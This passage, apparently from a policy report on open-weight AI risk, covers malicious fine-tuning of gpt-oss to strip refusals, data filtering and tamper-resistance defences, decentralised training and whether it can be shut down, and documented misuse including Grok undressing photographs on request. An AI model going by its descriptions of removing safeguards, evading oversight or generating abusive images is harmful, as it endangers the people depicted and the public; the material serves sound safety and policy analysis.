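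OpenAI created or adapted four of the biology tests. They covered practical know-how that scientists rarely write down, mistakes in laboratory procedures, long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and new troubleshooting questions based on 52 unpublished procedures. On the long-answer test, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the approximate expert baseline of 20%. The altered model still fell short of the experts at finding mistakes in procedures, despite extra training aimed at that skill.

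The altered model beat o3, OpenAI's closed reasoning model from earlier that year, by one point on practical know-how but scored lower on the other three tests. On four further tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the open DeepSeek R1. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but often by a small margin. It roughly tied with Kimi K2 on practical know-how and with all the other open models on the long answers, and had a clear lead only on the new troubleshooting questions.

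Training for cyberattacks achieved much less. The staff trained the model on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the player breaks into a program to find hidden text. The model's score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. The staff also tested models on five simulated computer networks, four of them easy, and every model, including o3, scored 0% unless it had hints.

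In this case there were no refusals to remove, because gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. The study estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would probably attract attention.

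According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the altered model had not reached High in either field. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. OpenAI therefore judged that the release would add little risk and published the weights on 5 August.

The study is a much more serious test than counting refusals, but it has limits, which the researchers acknowledged. Their training sets were small and their software for running the model was simple, so a better-prepared attacker might have got further. But they did not train the rival open models for harm, so they probably understated how dangerous those models already were and overstated how much danger gpt-oss added.

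The choice of o3 as a yardstick is more debatable. "Below o3" sounds reassuring only because OpenAI had placed o3 below High. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reported that o3 scored 43.8% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Answering such questions is a long way from making a weapon, but the comparison with o3 will do little to reassure anyone who thinks OpenAI's threshold for High is too lenient.

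### What has changed since

Open-weight models have improved enough that neither half of the cyber result still describes them. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes, tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest closed models at cyber tasks. But in a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it network access.

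K3's 17 steps and gpt-oss's 0% are not directly comparable because OpenAI used different simulated networks, but the difference is still large. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that K3 needed no retraining to get this result because its safeguards did not block offensive work.

In biology, SecureBio reports that leading models have passed its human-expert baselines and are still improving. That finding covers the frontier as a whole, but if open models are three to ten months behind, the best open models have probably overtaken o3 in biology as well, since o3 came out in April 2025.

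The developer of a leading open model can therefore no longer argue, as OpenAI did, that its model is weaker than o3. The other argument, that similar models are already available, gets easier to make with every release. Wallace and colleagues had warned that a series of releases could take open models past the High line without any one of them seeming like a big step, and they urged developers to also consider the absolute level of risk.

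Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released between January and October 2025 and found that only OpenAI had reported tests of this kind. A government could make such tests a condition of release.

### Leaving the dangerous material out

If training cannot reliably remove knowledge from a model, a developer can try to prevent the model from learning it by filtering the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on the full text and others on a filtered version.

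The researchers compiled a list of terms common in writing about biological threats, and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. In the strictest version, they dropped all the flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the data for a final, more specialised stage. In a milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents from the final stage and put back those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much compute as training the model.

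The researchers measured the effect of filtering with a public test of fairly harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. A model can score 46% on the usual multiple-choice form by always picking the longest answer, so they removed questions that other models could guess and made a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

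The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. This took about 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after the model processes a batch of text. The filtered models resisted throughout, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, as an innocent user might do, quickly removed the competing safeguards in the study but did not affect the filtered models.

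OpenAI had also filtered gpt-oss's training data, with much less success. It removed about half of several biology datasets, but gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this cut. Halving the text on a subject evidently leaves plenty to learn from. Casper and colleagues say developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to compare them properly.

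Even better filters would not stop a model from using a fact it never learned if the user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Models that can search the web could look up such passages themselves. Circuit breaking, a further safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, reduced this problem. But no safeguard in the study withstood the combination of further training and supplied information.

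This matters less if the information is easy to search for, because the attacker could read it without a model. But experts search better than beginners, and a model with knowledge of the field may likewise find and combine material that one without it would miss. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

Filtering training data works better for removing knowledge than for preventing behaviour. Facts about a particular virus come from a small share of documents, which a developer can find and remove. Rudeness, or willingness to help with a crime, does not depend on particular facts, and models trained on data without toxic text have sometimes been easier to prompt into producing it. Hacking is also a difficult case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

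### Training a model to resist training

Most research on tamper resistance has started from a finished model, because few researchers can afford to pre-train one. In one family of methods, developers simulate attacks during training. They repeatedly fine-tune a copy of the model on dangerous material, measure how quickly the dangerous ability returns, and adjust the original so that the ability returns more slowly next time. Other methods, including circuit breaking, are meant to corrupt the model's internal representation of a subject so that later training has less to build on.

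Developers of such defences have often reported that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of further training. Casper and colleagues report that the best lasted several hundred steps when other researchers tested them. The longest-lasting defences tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *TamperBench* (2026) ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, some with these defences built in, and those defences largely failed.

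Part of the gap comes from the choice of attack. Fine-tuning has many settings, and a defence may hold against the ones its inventors tried but fail against others. The rest comes from how long the attacker trains. A defence that holds for 500 steps and fails at 1,000 protects only against someone who stops early, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run more.

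Steps are also a poor measure of protection, because an attacker pays in dollars. The 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. Those 34 chip-hours would cost $93 at the H100 price of $2.74 used earlier. H200s usually cost more to rent, so about $200 is a fair estimate for the whole test. An efficient attacker could pay about $24. The compute formula gives 6 × (6.9×10⁹) × (3.05×10⁸), or 1.3×10¹⁹ FLOP, for the attack, and an H100 running at 40% of full speed can do that in nine hours.

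The model's original training took about 2.3×10²² FLOP, or $43,000 at the same price. Tests have therefore shown that the best-known defence of this kind withstands an attacker who spends less than half a percent of that amount. It may well survive more, because the researchers stopped testing before it failed, but another few thousand training steps would add only tens of dollars to the attacker's costs.

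O'Brien and colleagues reply that data may be a bigger obstacle than computing. The specialist documents and test questions they used had cost their creators more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. An attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and an expert's help. This argument is reasonable, and it suggests that filtering would do more to stop a lone amateur than a group with a trained biologist. But the researchers admit that nobody knows how good an attacker's data would have to be.

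### Does resistance grow with model size?

A safeguard that costs $200 to overcome on a 7-billion-parameter model might be acceptable if the cost rose steeply for the larger models that matter most. Two studies from 2026 give the first evidence on whether it does. Both used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models the researchers could afford were too small to do anything dangerous.

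Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and filtered medical content out of the training data by removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Before any attack, the filtering had a greater effect on larger models. The largest filtered model was only as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were filtered. The filtered models were also easier to teach to refuse medical questions, which is evidence against a common worry that a model cannot refuse what it does not recognise.

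As the filtered models grew, restoring their medical ability took less further training relative to their original training. Unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, weakened even faster with size. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing it took one-thirteenth as much text as undoing the best filtering.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary steps of pre-training, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical documents, to make the model worse at predicting them. They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model had to be trained on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The last column of the table divides the figure for suppression by their roughly 20 training tokens per parameter.

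| Parameters | Filtering documents | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression | Suppression figure as a share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million | 0.017% |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million | 0.010% |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million | 0.015% |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million | 0.010% |

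Resistance from filtering alone did not grow with model size. With suppression, it rose more than fivefold, and at the largest size it was 20 times that of filtering. This is the most hopeful result so far on size, but the absolute amounts of training are tiny. Training the largest model on 2.09 million tokens takes an H100 about half a minute and costs two cents. As a share of pre-training, the amount stayed between 0.01% and 0.02%, so resistance with suppression grew roughly in step with the models.

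These figures are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* mainly because the two teams measured different things. Matching a small, weak model at predicting medical text is much easier than answering specialist questions. Neither study shows what would happen in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, where each token of further training also takes more computation.

Models of DNA and proteins raise the same problem. Developers of some, including Evo 2, excluded data on dangerous pathogens from training, but Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge may persist and that common techniques can recover it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* found that AI coding assistants are enabling more people to do such work. It judged the risk from Evo 2 to be low because other public models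 already outperform it.

### What remains unsolved

The review by Casper and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, March 2026) lists 16 open problems. Three concern training data: which kinds of harm filtering can prevent, how to filter well across many languages and in images or video, and when a model can work out something dangerous from harmless documents. Three more concern training methods: making unlearning last, planting false beliefs about dangerous procedures without side effects, and stopping a model from using harmful information that it looks up.

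Another four problems concern testing. There is no agreed set of attacks that a model should have to withstand, and most research covers only fine-tuning, although people can alter a model in many other ways. No one knows which attacks are worth running, or how to test the thousands of altered models that people upload.

The remaining six deal with release and tracking. A developer could keep part of a model on its own servers for a trial period, but attackers might reconstruct the missing part, and constant traffic between the two parts makes the model slow. Encrypting large models or locking them to particular chips is currently impractical. Investigators could use a hidden watermark to identify altered versions of a public model, but fine-tuning the model or merging it with another can erase the watermark. They could also compare model weights, but checking every pair of models on a site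 like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Proving cryptographically that a developer left out certain data still takes far too much computation for large training runs.

According to the review, people can undo any safeguard with enough data and training, so the practical aim is to make this expensive. Developers have little commercial reason to pay for such protection. The reviewers checked the documentation for ten model families. They found mentions of selecting training data for safety in six, most of them brief, and no mention of training the model to resist tampering.

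## Can a capable model be trained over the internet?

Most of what small actors can do with AI depends on large companies publishing their model weights. If those companies stopped, a small group would have to pre-train its own model, and very few can rent a large cluster for months. They could instead pool machines over the internet. This works, but the best-documented model trained this way so far roughly matches the standard Meta reached in 2023.

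In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish between two activities that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a training run across several distant sites. In decentralised training, a community contributes the machines and no central body is in charge. No project had fully achieved decentralised training when they wrote. The projects that people call decentralised have independent participants but also some kind of coordinator.

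Large companies use distributed training because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. OpenAI combined several data centres to train GPT-4.5, and Google did the same for Gemini 1.5. Smaller customers can now buy a similar service. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial service that joins two data centres 83 kilometres apart with 12 strands of dedicated optical fibre, so customers can use them as one cluster.

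Distributed training probably doesn't make large developers much harder to find. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argue that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for a frontier run, even across several sites. But the article uses "decentralized" for what Kryś and colleagues call distributed training, and the argument doesn't cover strangers who pool their own machines.

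### Why ordinary connections are too slow

The simplest way to share a training run is to give every participant a full copy of the model. Each participant processes a different batch of text and works out how every weight should change. They then average their changes, update their copies and start on new batches.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over home internet connections. At 32 bits per parameter, each participant has to send about 21 trillion bits for each update and receive as many back. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, so sending and receiving one update takes about 8 days. DeepSeek-V3 needed roughly 235,000 updates, so the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

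With the same connection and method, participants could synchronise a model of at most about 600 million parameters within ten minutes. Synchronising a larger model in that time would require a method that exchanges less data.

### Synchronising less often

The most important method for doing this is DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Every participant starts from the same weights and trains alone for many steps on its own share of the data. It then compares its weights with the ones it started from, and sends only the difference. The participants average these differences, apply the average to the shared model, and begin another round from the result. In the simplest version:

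new shared weights = old shared weights − α × average of (old shared weights − participant's weights)

The number α controls how far the shared model moves. If α is 1, the new shared model is the average of all the participants' models.

DiLoCo reports training for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. Exchanging every 500 steps cuts the traffic by a factor of 500, which reduces the 5,000 years to 10.

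This saving makes training less efficient, because the copies drift apart while they train separately, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. According to research that Epoch AI cites, going from one participant to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, a run with 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to produce an equally good model. Nobody has tested that extrapolation at anything like this scale.

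### Sending smaller updates

Participants can also compress what they send. They can store each number with fewer digits and leave out most of the numbers, since a few weights usually account for much of the change. Each participant records what it left out and adds it to its next update, so small changes are eventually sent.

The training software described in *Covenant-72B* divides an update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the block. A block therefore takes 64 × 14, or 896 bits, compared with 131,072 bits at full precision, a 146-fold reduction. The participants also exchanged updates only once every 30 steps, which brings the total reduction to about 4,400-fold. A reduction of that size would cut Epoch's 5,000 years to a little over one.

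A later version of DiLoCo sends different parts of the model at different times while the chips keep training, so in the best case participants spend hardly any time waiting. Epoch AI concluded that combinations of these methods could probably support frontier-scale training over the internet, although nobody has tried them all together in a large run.

### Splitting the model

Both methods still require each participant to hold the whole model, which rules out most home computers. The alternative is to split the model, so that one machine holds the first few layers and passes its results to another that holds the next few. The machines exchange these intermediate results rather than copies of the weights.

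Larger models suit this method better. If a network's layers become twice as wide, the traffic between machines doubles but the computation quadruples, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data. The start-up Pluralis Research found a way to compress the intermediate results by up to 100 times and used this to train an 8-billion-parameter model.

But if one machine in such a chain is slow or goes offline, the others have to wait or find a replacement. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, try to avoid this by giving each block of layers its own training goal, so that it can learn without feedback from the blocks after it. On a small text dataset, their model's prediction error was 1.36, compared with about 1.32 for a model trained in the normal way.

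The start-up then simulated unreliable connections. When 86% of updates arrived in time, the model learned as well as it did with all of them (an error of 1.91 in both cases). When only 22% arrived in time, the error rose to 2.29. Waiting longer for late updates solved the problem but slowed the run. These are the company's early tests of its own product on a very small model, so they provide little evidence about whether the idea would work at a useful size.

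### Reinforcement learning with remote workers

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pre-training, because much of the work is generating attempts at problems. A remote machine needs a copy of the model to do this, but it only has to send back text. That copy can be a few updates out of date, so the machine can keep working while it downloads the next version.

Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2 in 2025. The company started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and used more than 800 remote machines to generate attempts. These machines did four times as much computing as the ones that updated the weights.

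Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though it is unclear whether the remote workers contributed. Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster for INTELLECT-3. The company has as much experience of decentralised training as anyone, so this suggests a cluster is still better for those who can afford one.

### What Covenant-72B achieved

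The best-documented large decentralised pre-training run is Covenant-72B, a 72.7-billion-parameter model that the start-up Covenant AI announced in March 2026. Training it on about 1.1 trillion tokens took about 4.8×10²³ FLOP.

Participants could join without permission and earned cryptocurrency through a network called Bittensor, so they had an incentive to cheat. To detect cheating, a program called a validator applied samples of their updates to the model and measured whether its predictions improved. It gave a participant a negative score if an update helped more on random text than on the text the participant was supposed to have used for training, because this suggested that the participant had copied someone else's work. The software also scaled down unusually large updates so that no single participant could control the model.

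Press reports give different numbers of participants because they count different things. Clark's *ImportAI 449* gives about 20, while BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) gives more than 70. According to the paper, the software accepted at most 20 updates per round and used 16.9 on average, out of an average of 24.4 active participants. At least 70 took part at some point. The true number may be higher because the paper counted network identities, which can change hands.

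Each participant had at least eight B200 GPUs. In each round, participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter run from 2024, was about 82%.

The 94.5% figure calls for some caution. The paper says it assumes connections of at most 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. But its compression figures imply that each update was about 2 gigabytes. Uploading that at the stated speed would take more than two minutes, and downloading the updates of 19 other participants would take about ten. The real connections were probably several times faster, or the paper's "megabits" should read "megabytes". Either way, the result does not show that a model this size can train efficiently over home broadband.

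The table compares Covenant-72B with INTELLECT-1 and with Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 32.7 | 67.1 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 71.8 | 80.9 | 79.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 44.8 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 77.4 | 81.6 | 82.6 |
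| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 43.8 | 44.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag (finishing a passage) | 70.3 | 80.6 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous words) | 63.3 | 75.9 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B did better than Llama 2 70B on two tests and worse on five. It used a little over half as much compute, since Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens. Better data may explain some of that efficiency, because Covenant AI could draw on two more years of research into training data. The model's MMLU score was only 62.5% before a final stage of training on 14 billion tokens of better text. A fair test of training over the internet would compare it with training the same model on the same data in a single data centre, and no one has done that at this scale.

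After fine-tuning, Covenant's chat model scored 26.3% on a set of competition maths problems, compared with 10.7% for Llama 2's chat model, but it did worse than Llama 2's on some tests of multi-step reasoning. Clark says people would have enjoyed using Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it seems a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

Covenant-72B was also not cheap to train. The paper records 6,190 rounds, which take about three months at 21 minutes each. The accepted updates therefore took about 295,000 chip-hours, and all the active participants together used about 426,000. At Runpod's price for the newer B300, about $9 per chip-hour, this would cost $2.7 million to $3.8 million. Doing the same number of operations on rented H100s would cost about $0.9 million by the earlier cost ladder. B200s should rent for less than B300s, so the real difference is smaller, but pooling does not seem to have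 saved money overall, although it meant the organisers did not have to pay for the computing in cash.

### The break with Bittensor

Covenant AI left Bittensor a month after announcing the model. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of secretly keeping control of a network that was supposed to have no owner. Dare alleged that Steeves had stopped payments to Covenant's projects, removed its power to moderate its own community channels and sold tokens to pressure it. Bittensor's token fell 15% within two hours.

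The next day, The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* reported that Steeves denied being able to stop the payments. Whoever was right, the episode shows how fragile these projects are. The company that had organised Bittensor's most successful training run could leave overnight, and many of the participants had taken part to earn a token whose price depended on the company staying.

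Steeves then promised a much larger model, saying "We are going to train 1 Trillion" parameters, according to *teutonic is live const is cooking* on TAO Daily, a Bittensor fan site. BlockEden.xyz said supporters had timed the run to coincide with the American financial regulator's review of a proposed Bittensor investment fund.

There is no public sign that this run took place. The renamed project, Teutonic, began in April 2026 with a model of 0.9 billion parameters. By June it was working on one with 24 billion, according to TAO Daily's *teutonic sn3 is cooking a 24b looped transformer*. Its published model, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I*, has 10 billion.

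Teutonic is also more of a contest than a shared training run like Covenant's. Competitors submit improved versions of a model, and whoever has the best one collects the entire reward until someone beats it. It is hard to see how this could produce a trillion-parameter model unless individual competitors could train one themselves. Covenant AI said it would continue its work elsewhere, but it does not seem to have announced a larger run since.

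### What home computers add

Covenant's participants all had data-centre chips. The Agora run described earlier is a better guide to what ordinary people's machines can do, because most of its 330 machines had consumer graphics cards. Over 40 days they performed about 2.6×10²² FLOP, an average of 7.5×10¹⁵ operations per second. Nineteen H100s running at 40% of full speed could do the same, and renting them for 40 days would cost about $50,000.

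This is a technical achievement, but it yielded little computing for the effort of organising hundreds of volunteers. At the same rate per machine, matching Covenant-72B in 40 days would take about 6,000 machines. Matching Marin's 535-billion-parameter run would take more than 30,000, even if adding machines caused no further losses.

Marin also had little money of its own, but it planned to use donated chips for that run, with about five times as much compute as Covenant-72B used. So far, a single donor has helped open AI development more than any network of volunteers has.

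### Will decentralised training catch up?

In December 2025, Epoch AI forecast that decentralised training would not catch up with the frontier this decade. The largest decentralised pre-training runs had used between 6×10²² and 6×10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4. But the compute used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the compute used in frontier runs had recently grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up around mid-2031.

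Epoch doubted that the 20-fold growth could last, because someone has to supply the chips. The world has plenty of them, equivalent to 15.7 million H100s by Epoch's estimate, while the largest single data centre had about 300,000. Persuading owners to contribute their chips is much harder than finding enough of them, so Epoch looked at how large other pooled computing projects had become.

Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate how proteins move, is the largest volunteer computing project so far. At its peak it reached 2.4×10¹⁸ operations per second, more than the world's top 500 supercomputers combined at the time. Running at that speed for 100 days would provide about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. But protein simulations split into separate pieces far more easily than training does, and Kryś and colleagues warn against converting the raw speed directly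 into training capacity.

Bitcoin gives a much higher figure. Its network uses equipment worth about $30 billion, and Epoch estimates that the same money would build an AI data centre capable of a 3×10²⁷ FLOP training run. Bitcoin's specialised machines cannot train AI models, so the comparison only shows how much hardware people will buy when a network pays them. Bitcoin has also had more than fifteen years to attract that money, and an AI network would have to convince participants that its model was worth something.

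From these comparisons, Epoch concluded that decentralised runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold, and that their fast growth might last another three to six years. That time estimate looks too generous, because at 20-fold a year even a 5,000-fold expansion would take less than three years. By then the frontier would also have grown, and would still be about 20 times ahead. This strengthens Epoch's main conclusion, since on its own figures decentralised training would reach its growth limit before it caught up.

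The evidence from 2026 also suggests slower growth. If the 20-fold trend had held, the largest run would have reached about 10²⁵ FLOP by now. Covenant-72B used 4.8×10²³, within the range Epoch had already reported for 2025. Epoch had put Covenant's network at 9×10¹⁷ operations per second, but the paper's figures imply an average of about 6×10¹⁶ over the run, a fifteenth as much.

A possible exception comes from Macrocosmos, another Bittensor company. Its *Orion-100B* announced pre-training at the scale of 100 billion parameters, with the model split across machines, a year after the company launched a 15-billion-parameter attempt. The model would be larger than Covenant-72B, but compute also depends on the amount of training text. To stay on Epoch's trend, Orion would have needed about 20 trillion tokens, close to the 18 trillion that Marin planned for its largest run. Decentralised models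 are getting bigger, but there is little evidence that their training compute is growing 20-fold a year.

One slow year is weak evidence when there are so few projects, and another Covenant-sized network could appear quickly if token prices rose. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the leading start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million, so there is money for more attempts. But large companies can copy any method that works, and they have faster connections and many more chips. For the rest of this decade, decentralised training will probably produce models that trail both the frontier and the best freely downloadable models.

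### Could anyone switch it off?

Some people worry more about who controls these models than about how capable they are. Running an open-weight model for many users normally requires chips in a data centre, which a government can order to stop. Kryś and colleagues point out that a true peer-to-peer network would have no single site or operator to receive such an order. New machines could join without approval, and the network would reorganise itself whenever some dropped out. They add that developers of decentralised AI know about this problem but have no clear solution.

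No existing project has got that far. Covenant's run depended on its validator to choose the updates and on the storage company Cloudflare to distribute them, while Agora used a central service to admit machines. A court order to any of these would at least have disrupted the run that relied on it. The Bittensor dispute suggests that payments are another weak point, since participants with expensive chips are unlikely to keep contributing without pay.

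These weak points may not last, because people in the field see them as flaws. Steeves responded to Covenant's departure by predicting projects that would "run headless", without a company in charge. Running a finished model over the internet is also becoming more practical. Toth and Oprisa split a 75.8-billion-parameter network across three machines on the public internet and generated output with it, although they were testing speed and memory rather than a useful model.

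Supporters of decentralised training can reply that open protocols are easier to inspect than a company's private servers. Covenant's participants could see where everyone's updates were stored, and the blockchain recorded which network identities had contributed. Covenant AI also published versions of the model from different points in its training, so outsiders could test how its abilities developed. Closed laboratories rarely allow anything similar. A regulator seeking early warning of a dangerous capability would learn more from a run like this than from a company's press release.

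But being able to watch a run doesn't mean being able to stop it, and the organisers choose whether to make it open. A criminal group could use the same methods in private, on machines rented under several names. In designs like Agora's, where each participant holds only part of the weights, outsiders may have no complete model to test. A regulator inspecting Covenant-72B would also have learned little about the people behind it, since even its makers could say only that there were at least 70 of them.

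An off switch no longer matters much for Covenant-72B, because Covenant AI published the weights under a permissive licence and anyone can keep a copy. It would matter for a model that existed only in pieces on thousands of machines and was more capable than anything people could download. No such model exists, and building one would take far more computing power than these networks have gathered so far. If one did appear, a register of chips might cover participants with eight B200s each, but not people with gaming cards at home.

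## What harm have individuals and small groups done with such models?

The best-documented harm so far is the use of image generators to make sexual pictures of real women and children. Cybercrime is the next best documented, and it grew quickly in the autumn of 2026. Most of the evidence on biological weapons and terrorism consists of experiments and warnings. None of the offenders described below trained a model from scratch.

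Official and press reports often call all of this "AI-enabled" crime without explaining how the offender accessed the model. That detail determines which rule could have helped, because a company can cut off a customer of its hosted service but not someone running a downloaded copy.

### Sexual images of adults

An ordinary image generator cannot depict a particular private person whose face was not in its training data, but an adapter trained on a few photographs of that person can make this possible. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, searched for such altered models on Hugging Face and on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. They relied on the information published alongside the models and did not run them.

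The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* reports that one site alone offered nearly 35,000 models built to depict identifiable people, mostly women. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, an average of more than 400 downloads per model. These figures don't show how many images people made or how many victims there were, because someone might use one download to make thousands of images or none.

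In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) analysed 230,000 models and more than 40 million images on Civitai and found a disproportionate rise in sexual content and in deepfakes aimed at women.

In this trade, one person modifies a model and hundreds of others use the result. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that people had long made such pictures with Photoshop, but that took skill. Once someone has shared an adapter, its users need very little skill.

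Hosted services have caused the same harm. Around New Year 2026, Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, edited photographs to undress people when users asked. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. So keeping a model's weights secret does not prevent abuse if the company fails to block it. But after governments protested, Grok's owner could restrict the feature for everyone at once.

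### Sexual images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed. Its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that analysts found 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, so the number of still images must have fallen by about a third.

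The number of AI-generated still images of child sexual abuse then rose again. The IWF (2026) announced in October that it had found more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the figures as 6,310 for the first half of 2026 and 4,512 for 2025.

Headlines about this material can differ widely because they count different things. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154% in a year* (2026) counts reports, which rose from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025. A single report can contain many images, so a 154% rise in reports is compatible with a 14% rise in images and videos.

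All these counts probably miss many cases. According to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026), analysts label a picture as AI-generated if it contains obvious mistakes or if the victim identifies it as fake. As generators improve, they will make fewer such mistakes. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that analysts often recognise a fake only because they already know the victim from earlier abuse images. It adds that AI-generated material is still a small share of all the material the charity handles.

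The totals cover material from every kind of tool, so they don't show what share came from modified models. But the IWF describes offenders fine-tuning image generators on photographs of real abuse, which victimises the survivors again. It says an adapter can learn a particular child's appearance from as few as 20 pictures in 15 minutes. More recently, its analysts have seen single applications that combine several of these tools and require no technical skill. As with adult deepfakes, a small number of people modify the models and many more use the results.

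Children's own reports are even harder to attribute to a particular tool. In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes that the images could come from AI models, "nudification" apps or ordinary image editing.

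### Cyberattacks

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. The agency attributed the rise to attackers combining free hacking software with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

The hacking software is called an agentic framework. It gives a language model a goal, such as getting into a company's network, and the tools to pursue it. The model takes an action, then uses the result to choose the next one. Security companies use such programs to test their clients' defences (penetration testing), but the programs work just as well against companies that haven't given permission.

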